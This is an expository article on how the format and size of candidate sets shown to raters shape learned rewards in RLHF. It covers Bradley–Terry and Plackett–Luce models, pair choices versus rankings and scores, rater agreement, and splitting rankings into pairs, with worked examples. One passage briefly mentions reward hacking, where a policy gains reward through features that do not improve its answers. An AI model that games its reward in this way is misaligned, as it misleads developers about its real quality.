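# How the number and diversity of candidate responses shown to raters shape learned rewards

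## From raters' comparisons to a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but a reader can tell a better one from a worse one. A rater compares several responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns from such comparisons to give each response a numerical score, called the learned reward. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The learned reward depends on both what the raters liked and which responses the developers showed them.

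The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one part of "post-training", the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. A newer, related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Developers still use raters' preferences to train for things that are hard to check, chiefly style and subtler aspects of behavior.

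### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, using a recipe that Lambert treats as canonical. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which could continue any text, and fine-tuned it on answers that contractors had written so that it would respond to instructions. The comparisons came after this fine-tuning.

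The developers give the model a prompt and sample several responses for comparison. These responses form the candidate set for that prompt. They differ because the model defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, a model that does this is called a policy.

A rater then reads the candidates and records a judgment. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. The example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and a current source is worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The dataset records the prompt, the two answers and which one the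 rater chose. This choice alone doesn't show whether the rater preferred the answer for the correct name, the caution or the greater length.

Next, the developers train a reward model, which takes any prompt and response and returns a single number. They usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small one that outputs a score. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. In a separate test, they split the raters into groups and trained reward models leaving one group out. These models predicted the preferences of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Two raters agreed 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

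In the last step, the policy answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, here proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater judges the answers at this stage. After this training, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

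The developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model's responses. Responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained are *on-policy*, though Lambert notes that people who build preference datasets often use the word more loosely, for responses from the same family of models. Fresh samples could help because a reward model trained on the old policy's answers will have to score the new policy's answers, which may look quite different. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by training some policies with new comparisons throughout and others with comparisons of the original model's samples only. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the policy trained with fresh data 71% of the time. For continuing a passage in a given style, raters preferred the two about equally, perhaps because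 those tasks needed very little data.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit a reward model, the developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that response A beats response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

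Here x is the prompt, r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference between the two rewards is the margin. If a reward model gives GPT-4's answer about South Africa 1.4 and the other answer 0.4, the margin is 1. Since σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, the model implies that a rater would pick GPT-4's answer about 73% of the time. A margin of 0 implies an even chance, a margin of 2 about 88%, and a margin of 3 about 95%.

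Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For a chosen response c and a rejected response j, the loss on one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,c) - r(x,j)\big)$$

With a margin of 1 in favor of the response the rater chose, the loss is 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other response, the loss would be 1.31. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the margin is one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A comparison whose outcome the model already predicts with confidence therefore changes the model very little.

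The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. If we add 100 to both scores, the margin is still 1, the probability is still 73%, and the loss is still 0.31. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since raters only compare responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a prompt-dependent term, and shows that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. The optimal policy is the same because a bonus that every response to a prompt receives gives the policy no reason to favor any of them. In practice, developers pick a convenient level. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward so that the contractors' own written answers averaged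 zero.

A response with a reward of 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 1 on another. Doubling every reward, however, turns a margin of 1 into a margin of 2 and a 73% preference into an 88% one, so the data constrain the scale of the rewards as long as the Bradley–Terry assumption holds.

Liu and colleagues consider a simplified reward that is a weighted sum of a response's features. Fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. If both responses in every pair have a feature to the same degree, the difference is always zero and the comparisons carry no information about that feature's weight. The choice of candidates therefore determines which weights can be learned from raters' comparisons. Lambert points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all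 the responses shown may be wrong.

### From the reward to the policy

Developers rarely let the policy chase the reward freely. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where π is the policy, π_ref the starting model, y a response drawn from π, KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another), and β the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues give as one of its purposes that it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, that is, among responses somewhat like those the raters judged. It also keeps the answers varied, and it limits reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through features that do not make its answers better.

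The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, so a reward margin of Δ between two responses changes their relative odds by a factor of e^(Δ/β). With β at 1, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7. With β at 0.1, the same margin multiplies them by about 22,000, and a margin of only 0.1 multiplies them by 2.7. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that errors that look minor during reward learning can grow large during optimization. Small distortions in how raters judge a candidate set are worth tracing for the same reason.

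Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It runs the exact solution backward: the reward of a response must equal β times the log of how much more probable the best policy makes it than the starting model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels in any comparison. Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself,

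$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(j \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j \mid x)}\right)$$

which falls as the policy raises the chosen response, relative to the starting model, by more than it raises the rejected one. DPO still learns a reward, then, but an implicit one, and the choice of pairs acts on the policy with no other model in between.

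### Three things called "best-of-n"

The phrase "best-of-n" turns up in this literature for three different operations, sometimes for two of them in one paper.

Ziegler and colleagues used a *pick-the-best format*, in which raters saw four responses and chose the best one. Their reward model treats the chance that a response is picked as e^r for that response divided by the sum of e^r over all four, where r is a response's reward. This extends the Bradley–Terry rule from two responses to four. Applying the rule repeatedly to the remaining responses extends it to full rankings, which is called the Plackett–Luce model. A response whose reward is 1 higher than that of three equally rewarded alternatives is picked 48% of the time, compared with 73% when it is paired with only one of them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) recounts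 that later work on summarization moved from groups of four to pairs.

"Best-of-N" can also describe a way of building training data by selecting pairs from a larger set of responses, called *best-of-N pair construction*. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) sampled 64 responses to a prompt, used a preference model to find the best and worst, and added them to a new reward model's training set as the chosen and rejected responses. Others pair the best response with a random one, and *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyzes both methods. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also selects pairs for DPO from a larger pool of scored responses.

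The number of responses can also refer to how many are drawn when someone uses the finished model. In *best-of-N sampling*, the system draws N responses, scores them with a reward model and returns the top one, without changing the finished model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes the procedure as widely used. Ignoring ties, the reward model scores the winner above one further random draw with probability N/(N + 1), which is 98.5% for 64 responses. This probability doesn't measure whether a person would prefer the winner. Pace and colleagues also used best-of-N sampling, with 64 responses, to test the reward models that their 64-response pairs had helped to train.

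That small n can mean two different numbers. The set size, K, is how many responses one rater sees together in one task. The pool size, N, is how many responses the developers sample for a prompt before they pick a chosen and a rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank K = 4 to K = 9 responses at a time, and each ranking yielded K(K − 1)/2 pairs, from 6 to 36. In the main experiments of Pace and colleagues, N was 64 but K was only 2, because their preference model compared responses two at a time in a tournament. Raising K gives the rater more to read and places each response alongside more others. Raising N can leave the rater's task unchanged and affect only which responses end up in the training pair.

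### What the designer decides

Because human comparisons are slow and expensive, many developers prompt a language model to act as the rater instead. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now come from a strong model rating the outputs of other models. Lambert also reprints a typical judging prompt, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. It instructs the AI judge not to let the order or length of the responses affect its decision, evidently because its writers expected that either might.

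Whoever the rater is, the designer of the comparison makes four choices. The first is how many responses to show together. Past reasons for the number have been practical. Ziegler and colleagues used four to get more out of a rater's single reading of a long prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues used four to nine to collect comparisons faster. The second choice is which responses to show, whether samples from the policy, outputs of several models, or the extremes of a large pool. The third is the order and position in which the responses appear. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because few people have studied how small changes to it affect users. The fourth is whether the rater must report a winner, a full ranking, or a score for each response.

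## Pairs, best picks, rankings and scores: what each format records and costs

Suppose a rater reads a prompt and four answers, and thinks A is best, then B, then C, then D. How much of that opinion ends up in the dataset depends on what the designer asks the rater to report.

The simplest format is a *pair choice*, in which the rater sees two responses and names the better one, sometimes with the option of calling a tie. If the rater prefers B to C, the dataset records only that B beat C. In the *pick-the-best* format, a rater who sees A, B, C and D and names A implies that A beats the other three. That covers three of the six possible pairs and leaves B, C and D unordered. In the *best-and-worst* format, the rater also names D as the worst, which implies that B and C beat D and leaves only B and C unordered. A *full ranking* covers all six pairs. With *separate scores*, the rater gives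 each response a number on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, and the developers work out the order from the numbers. That also covers all six pairs, unless the rater gives two responses the same number.

A best pick from K responses implies K − 1 pairwise comparisons, a best and worst pick implies 2K − 3, and a ranking implies K(K − 1)/2. Counting pairs exaggerates what the developers learn, though, because the comparisons aren't independent. A rater who judged all six pairs of four responses one by one could give 64 different sets of answers, including circular ones in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while a ranking of the four has only 24 possible orders. Bits are a fairer measure, and the most information an answer can carry, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers.

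| Format, with K = 4 unless stated | Possible answers | Pairs implied | Most information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair choice (K = 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick the best | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Best and worst | 12 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Full ranking | 24 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Separate scores, 1 to 7 | 2,401 | up to 6 | 11.2 |

The figure for scores overstates how much they record about preferences between responses. Four scores can put four responses in only 75 different orders, counting ties, which amounts to 6.2 bits. The other 5 bits record how good the responses are and how far apart they are, which may also be useful.

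Raters never supply the maximum information, because that would require every possible answer to be equally likely in advance and the rater to make no errors. In the earlier example, one response has a margin of 1 over three equal rivals, and raters pick it 48% of the time. If nobody knows in advance which response is the good one, a single pick carries 0.17 bits about which it is, out of a possible 2. A choice between two of the four, drawn at random, carries 0.08 bits out of a possible 1. The four-way pick is still twice as informative as the pair, but developers need at least a dozen picks to get the 2 bits that the table lists for one.

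Larger sets also bring diminishing returns. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulated raters who teach a program to tell positive words from negative ones by labeling, picking or ranking them. Each extra word in the set added less information than the one before, especially when the raters were noisy.

### How OpenAI arrived at rankings

In an early version of their experiments at OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to score each text from 1 to 10, and ran into several problems. Good labelers would use the scale differently, so the researchers had to normalize the scores before combining them. If most texts deserved a 7 or an 8, a lazy labeler could always enter one of those scores and pass the quality checks. The scores also drifted during training, because labelers adjusted their standards as the policy's writing changed. Tests on synthetic tasks suggested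 that comparisons would be almost as useful as scores, so the researchers switched to asking labelers to pick the best of four texts.

The labelers worked for the contractor Scale AI. They learned the task from short instructions and about 50 to 100 comparisons that the authors had judged. Scale mixed in test questions on which several trusted labelers had already agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

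For its next summarization project, in 2020, OpenAI showed labelers pairs of summaries and had them mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time to collect comparisons faster. Comparisons from the same ranking task are so correlated that treating them as separate data points made the reward model overfit. OpenAI still used scores in the final evaluations, where labelers rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made something up.

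In each of these projects, the designers were trying to save people's time. That motive is weaker now that AI raters label most of the popular preference datasets.

### What agreement figures mean

One way to judge a format is by how often two raters give the same answer. On a four-way pick, random choices would match 25% of the time. In the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time. Agreement was lower when hired labelers were involved, though the paper contradicts itself on how much. In the main text, researchers and labelers agreed 38% of the time on the sentiment task and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. An appendix table gives those same two figures for agreement among labelers, and puts researcher–labeler agreement at 44% and 38%. In both versions, the labelers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and the researchers' rate.

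The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers presumably counts pairs, where chance is 50%. Equally clear preferences can produce both numbers, so the difference alone doesn't show that OpenAI had found much better labelers or a much better format. Suppose two raters choose independently, with the same probabilities, and one response has a margin of 1.63 over each rival. They agree 72.6% of the time when comparing it with one rival, but only 44% of the time when picking the best from a set of that response and three equal rivals, because there are more ways to differ.

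Even two agreement rates for pairs may not be comparable, because raters agree less often when the responses are closer in quality. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on two summaries from the same trained policy, and about 80% of the time when one summary came from a weaker model and the other from a person. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*. Their eight raters agreed 95% of the time on pairs whose known quality differed by an average of 2.6 points on a five-point scale, and 90% of the time when the average difference was 1.2. Ziegler and colleagues drew many of their sets of four from a single policy, which makes the responses harder to choose between.

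Agreement also varies between groups of raters, and screened raters do not always agree more often. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had not taken the screening test, and its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened raters did.

### The same responses, scored and compared

A better way to test a format is to keep the items fixed and change only the question. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) did this in *Peering Through Preferences*, using answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. People scored 1,000 responses from 1 to 7, and other people chose between the same responses in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. Four people judged each item. The researchers then converted the scores into choices, so that a 5 beats a 4, and checked whether these matched the choices people made directly.

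The two formats disagreed in 59.4% of comparisons, mostly because of ties. In about 45% of all comparisons, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, partly because a seven-point scale gives many responses the same score. In 14.2%, the two formats gave opposite winners. When comparisons with a tie in either format are excluded, the formats agreed about 66% of the time and gave opposite winners about 34% of the time.

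A third is still a lot of contradiction, but ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of it. Different people did the scoring and the choosing, and even people who all used the choice format didn't agree very well. A fourth rater matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. The results for an AI rater are harder to explain this way, because GPT-3.5 did both tasks. Its scores and choices gave opposite winners in about 38% of the comparisons where neither was a tie.

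The paper suggests that people weigh density and accuracy differently in the two formats, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a few raters' written explanations, and the paper's abstract conflicts with its worked example. According to the abstract, people favor dense answers when scoring, but in the example the scorers marked the dense answer down.

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to 553 new prompts, and people compared these picks with answers from a stronger OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people judged by choosing, plain Alpaca won 33.9% of the time, the score-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1%. When people judged by scoring, the score-trained model gained more, 5 points against 4.3. Bansal and colleagues conclude that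 a reward model does better when it is evaluated in the format it was trained on. The choice-trained model's lead under choosing is substantial, but I would not put weight on the score-trained model's lead under scoring, which amounts to about four prompts out of 553.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 experts use both formats to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5, rested for two days, and then compared the same paintings in 612 pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from pairs. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for scores. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7% when the researchers converted their scores into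 verdicts on the same pairs. The pairs always came after the scores, so seeing the paintings a second time may have raised agreement a little.

The improvement took much more of the experts' time. They spent roughly 108 hours on pairs and 7 on scores, and many more experts could have given scores in the time spent on pairs. The pairs also couldn't establish what a 2 or a 4 means, so Zhao and colleagues set that using the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on, and used the pairs to determine the order.

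### Are larger sets cheaper?

The argument for showing more responses at once is that raters read less for each comparison. If a rater judges all six pairs of four responses in separate tasks, they read the prompt six times and twelve responses in total. If they rank the four in one task, they read the prompt once and each response at least once. The table gives the number of responses read per implied pair and per bit of the theoretical maximum information. For a single pair choice, both values are 2.

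| Format | Per implied pair, K = 4 | Per implied pair, K = 9 | Per bit, K = 4 | Per bit, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | 1.33 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 2.84 |
| Best and worst | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 1.46 |
| Full ranking | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

Rankings become more efficient on both measures as the set grows. Picking the best of four responses, however, takes as much response reading per bit as choosing between two, and picking the best of nine takes more. Best-of-four picks reduce the prompt reading per bit, which is the reason Ziegler and colleagues gave for using them. Their Reddit posts ran to as many as 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the summaries to 75. At those lengths, a rater reads 650 tokens to make a pair choice, which yields at most 1 bit, and 800 tokens to make a four-way pick, which yields at most 2. The saving nearly disappears when the prompt is a one-line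 question and the answers are long.

A rater who ranks nine responses has to keep going back to them, so reading is only part of the work. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed people on sets of words. Picking the most positive of K words took about 4.0 + 0.63K seconds, and ranking them took about 4.4K − 0.3 seconds, including a step in which people marked words as positive or negative. For four words, that is 6.5 seconds for a pick and 17.3 for a ranking. In the simulations, the program needed 468 picks from sets of four to reach 75% accuracy, but only 191 rankings. At the measured speeds, that is about 51 minutes of picking or 55 of ranking, so the extra time per ranking cancelled out the benefit of needing fewer. Rankings did better with larger sets. Their estimated information per second kept rising up to ten words, while for picks it peaked at three.

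*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025) compared ranked lists with pairs in a simulation of 1,000 texts. Pairs derived from ranked lists recovered the true order less well than the same number of direct comparisons. But three rounds of ranking lists of ten recovered the order slightly better than 24 rounds of direct comparisons, with an eighth of the effort. The researchers assumed that ranking ten texts takes as much effort as five pair choices. Based on the word timings above, a person would take about 44 seconds to rank ten texts and 26 seconds to make five pair choices, if those choices were simple picks.

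Scores are also not reliably faster or slower than comparisons per judgment. Minni and colleagues measured 10.2 seconds to score a caption and about 9.5 to compare two. The difference was not significant, although they call comparisons faster in their abstract. They also cite an earlier study of paintings in which a score took 27 seconds and a comparison 10. The experts in the study by Zhao and colleagues typically took 12 to 46 seconds to score a painting and 21 to 28 to compare two. They spent much longer on pairs in total mainly because there were twelve times as many pairs as paintings.

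The raters in these studies judged words, captions or paintings. A language model's answer can run to several hundred words and contain a mistake in the middle, so a rater can't assess nine of them at a glance. The word timings therefore probably understate how quickly the work grows with the number of answers. None of these studies had the same people judge the same model answers in groups of two, four and nine.

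Tired or hurried raters may also stop reading carefully. Ziegler and colleagues suspected something like this when labelers preferred the trained model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the posts. Copied sentences are usually accurate and copying is quick to check, so labelers could work fast by looking mainly for that. Ziegler and colleagues blamed weak quality control under fast turnaround. Showing responses in sets of four may have encouraged skimming, but all the training data was collected that way, so there is no way to tell.

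A little skimming would cancel the benefit of the reduction in reading. If a rater picks the better of two responses 73% of the time, each choice provides 0.16 bits of information about which is better. At 64%, it provides 0.06 bits. This nine-point drop removes almost two thirds of the information, about the same proportion by which ranking four responses reduces the number read per implied pair.

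Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the rater and paid about $150 for 24,600 scores and $600 for 46,500 pair choices, asking about each pair in both orders. At those rates, scoring five responses to one prompt costs 3 cents, and comparing every pair of them costs 13 cents. Almost half of the comparisons were ties, which the researchers had to leave out when they trained the reward model on choices.

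## Turning a ranking into a reward

When a rater ranks four responses, the developers have to turn that ranking into four scores. They can model the probability of the whole order and find the rewards that make the observed orders most probable, which is called fitting the full likelihood. They can also split each order into pairs and train on the pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The two methods can produce different rewards from the same judgments if raters report only part of the order or rank carelessly.

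### The probability of an order

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of picks. The rater picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and continues until only one is left. Each pick follows the rule for the pick-the-best format, applied to the responses still available. For an order that runs from y₁ (best) to y_K (worst), the probability is the product of the picks:

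$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The values of e^r are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The rater picks A first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.67, and then picks B over C with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.49.

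The Bradley–Terry probabilities for the three pairs are 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.88 for A over C. Their product, 0.47, is close to 0.49, but it is the probability that a rater making three separate choices happens to agree with the order. Such a rater would give circular answers, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, 13% of the time, which is impossible in a ranking. In a ranking, putting A above B and B above C also guarantees that A is above C, yet the product still includes a factor of 0.88 for that comparison. Excluding the circular answers raises the probability of A, B, C to 0.54, which is further from 0.49, so it doesn't fix the problem.

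Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, give an equivalent description of the model. The rater adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, to each response's reward and sorts the responses by the result. The order of A and B then depends only on their own noisy values, so A finishes above B 73% of the time whether the rater ranks two responses or nine. Each pair taken from a full ranking thus follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the only mistake in splitting the ranking into pairs is treating them as independent. This assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which real raters may violate.

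### What splitting costs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyzed both methods. They assumed that raters follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response. Under those assumptions, both methods converge on the true reward as the number of rankings grows. With many rankings, the full likelihood has lower variance, so splitting needs more data to reach the same precision. Their guarantee for a limited number of rankings is weaker for the full likelihood because it contains a factor that grows with K, but they think the factor comes from a loose proof.

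The size of the loss is easiest to see when all K responses are equally good, because one can then calculate both variances exactly and convert them into the number of independent pair choices that would give the same precision.

| Responses ranked (K) | Pairs implied | Equivalent independent pairs, full likelihood | Equivalent independent pairs, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
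| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses about 6% of the information in a ranking of four responses and 12% in a ranking of nine. Developers could make up for this by collecting a few more rankings. Counting the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as 36 independent observations would be a much bigger mistake, because it overstates the evidence more than threefold. The learned rewards would still be right on average, but developers would be far too confident in them.

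Neither method helps with responses that rarely appear in the data. Zhu and colleagues show that, for any number of comparisons, there is a case with four possible responses where the one with the highest fitted reward has a true reward at least 0.1 below the best, on average. They fix this by lowering the estimated reward of rare responses in proportion to the uncertainty about them. They think the penalty OpenAI used to keep InstructGPT close to its starting model serves a similar purpose.

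### Splitting a partial ranking

Splitting a ranking into pairs can cause lasting errors in the learned reward if the rater reports only part of the order. When the rater picks only the best and worst of four responses, the dataset lacks a comparison between A and B exactly when they rank second and third, so the ranking affects which comparisons the developers see.

In the earlier example, response A has a margin of 1 over three equal rivals and finishes above any given rival, B, 73% of the time. When A and B both finish in the middle, A is ahead only 65% of the time. The format leaves out these comparisons, and A wins 75% of the rest. A reward model trained on the five implied pairs with equal weight therefore learns a margin of 1.08 instead of 1. This estimate is statistically inconsistent, meaning that more data will not correct the error.

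Khetan and Oh describe which pairs are safe to use. If the rater's answer establishes exactly which responses rank above and below a given response, developers can compare that response with each one below it, weighting the comparisons equally. In the best-and-worst format, this permits the three comparisons between the best response and the others, but not the two between the worst response and the middle ones. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, proved that for full rankings under Plackett–Luce no other selection of pairs is consistent. They specifically note that keeping only the top and bottom responses fails.

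For the same example, the table shows the margin that a reward model would learn under these rules from unlimited rankings of four responses when the true margin is 1.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Learned margin |
|---|---|
| All six | 1.00 |
| Best against each of the others | 1.00 |
| Best and worst against all the others | 1.08 |
| Best against worst only | 2.07 |

A reward model trained on only the best-against-worst pair would predict that raters choose A over a rival 89% of the time, but they do so 73% of the time.

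The full likelihood avoids this difficulty with partial rankings by adding up the probabilities of all the complete orders that fit the rater's answer. If the rater picks the best and worst of four responses, only two orders fit; with nine responses, 5,040 do. Khetan and Oh studied much longer lists, which have too many orders to add up, so splitting is the practical choice. In one simulation, each ranking covered 128 of 1,024 items and revealed which items held eight randomly chosen positions. The squared error of their weighted method fell in proportion to the number of rankings, while a naive method using random pairs with equal weights was inconsistent. With few rankings, though, an inconsistent method can have the smaller error because its estimates vary less, so a developer with little data might reasonably accept a margin of 1.08.

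Zhao and Xia also considered raters whose noise follows a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel one. If the pairwise formula matches that noise, keeping all the pairs with equal weight is the only consistent way to split a full ranking. Nobody knows the true shape of raters' noise, so a selection that is sound under both assumptions is a sensible default for full rankings.

### Why InstructGPT's reward model overfit

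The theory above assumes that a response's features are fixed and only their weights change. A real reward model is a large network that can also memorize its training responses. When OpenAI treated the InstructGPT pairs as separate data points, its reward model overfit in a single pass through the shuffled dataset.

Each response in a ranking of K appears in K − 1 pairs. Shuffling spreads those pairs across different batches, so a response from a ranking of nine can contribute to eight separate updates of the network. OpenAI had found that its reward models tended to overfit if they saw the same data more than once, and shuffling the pairs had much the same effect as repeating the data.

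The solution was to keep all the pairs from one ranking together as a single batch element. The network then scores each response once, and those scores give the loss on every pair for a single update. This gave much better accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons. It also took less computation, because the network processed each of nine responses once instead of eight times. The full likelihood also requires keeping a ranking's responses together, since its formula uses all K scores.

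OpenAI also divided the loss for each ranking by its number of pairs, so a ranking of nine responses counts the same as a ranking of four. Without the division, it would count six times as much. Neither weighting is ideal, because the longer ranking carries about three times as much information by the calculation for equally good responses, but dividing prevents a few long rankings from dominating a batch.

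### Are the lower ranks as reliable as the top one?

The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the rater is equally careful with every pick. But a person who has found the best of nine responses may not take much care in deciding which is sixth and which is seventh. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people to compare no more than seven options, while OpenAI's labelers sometimes ranked nine.

However, reliability may not fall steadily from top to bottom. *Exponential-Family Random Graph Models for Rank-Order Relational Data* (2012) compared people's rankings of how much they interacted with others to observations of their actual interactions. The fitted model suggested that people were least accurate about the middle ranks. Raters might plausibly recognize a very bad answer as easily as a very good one, but ranking acquaintances is very different from ranking pages of text, so the finding may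 not carry over.

A simple example shows what unreliable lower ranks would do to each method. Suppose A, B and C again have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the raters pick the best one as the model assumes but then order the other two by tossing a coin. With unlimited data, the methods learn these rewards:

| Method | A | B | C | Implied chance of B beating C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top picks only | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 73% |
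| Splitting into all pairs | 1.27 | 0.34 | 0 | 58% |
| Full likelihood | 1.14 | 0.21 | 0 | 55% |

Both methods that use the whole ranking learn that B is hardly better than C, and they also understate A's lead over C. The full likelihood has lower variance under ideal conditions, but it does slightly worse here because it gives the careless second pick the same weight as the first. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives the first pick more weight, since it accounts for two of the three pairs.

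Developers who suspect that raters assign the lower ranks carelessly could train on the top picks alone, but they would learn less about weak responses. In simulations by Khetan and Oh, the errors for low-scoring items were much larger when raters reported only the top positions, because those items seldom reached the top. A compromise is to fit a multiplier for all the rewards at each stage of the ranking. If raters choose second place at random, the multiplier for that stage goes to zero and those choices no longer affect the rewards.

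Ties are a milder problem. A full ranking forces raters to order responses they consider equally good. If they do so at random, each response wins half the time and the model correctly learns a margin of zero. The forced order does harm if raters break ties by an irrelevant rule, such as putting the response they read first on top.

### Do listwise methods train better models?

The theoretical advantage of the full likelihood is small, so it should be hard to detect in a trained model. Experiments that directly compared the two methods mostly support this.

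Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *LiPO*. They sampled eight responses per prompt from a 770-million-parameter model, ranked them with a larger reward model, and trained the smaller model with several losses. Two of these were versions of DPO, one using the full Plackett–Luce likelihood and the other weighting all pairs equally. An AI judge then compared the trained models' outputs with reference texts. On Reddit summaries, both versions won 67.1% of the time. On dialogues, the likelihood version won 43.3% and the pairwise version 44.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

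A third loss, called "lambda", did better, with 68.3% on summaries and 47.9% on dialogues. It also works on pairs, but it weights each pair according to how far apart the two responses' quality labels are and where the model being trained currently ranks them. People who saw one summary from each of the three models chose the lambda model's summary 40% of the time, the pairwise model's 19% and the likelihood model's 16%.

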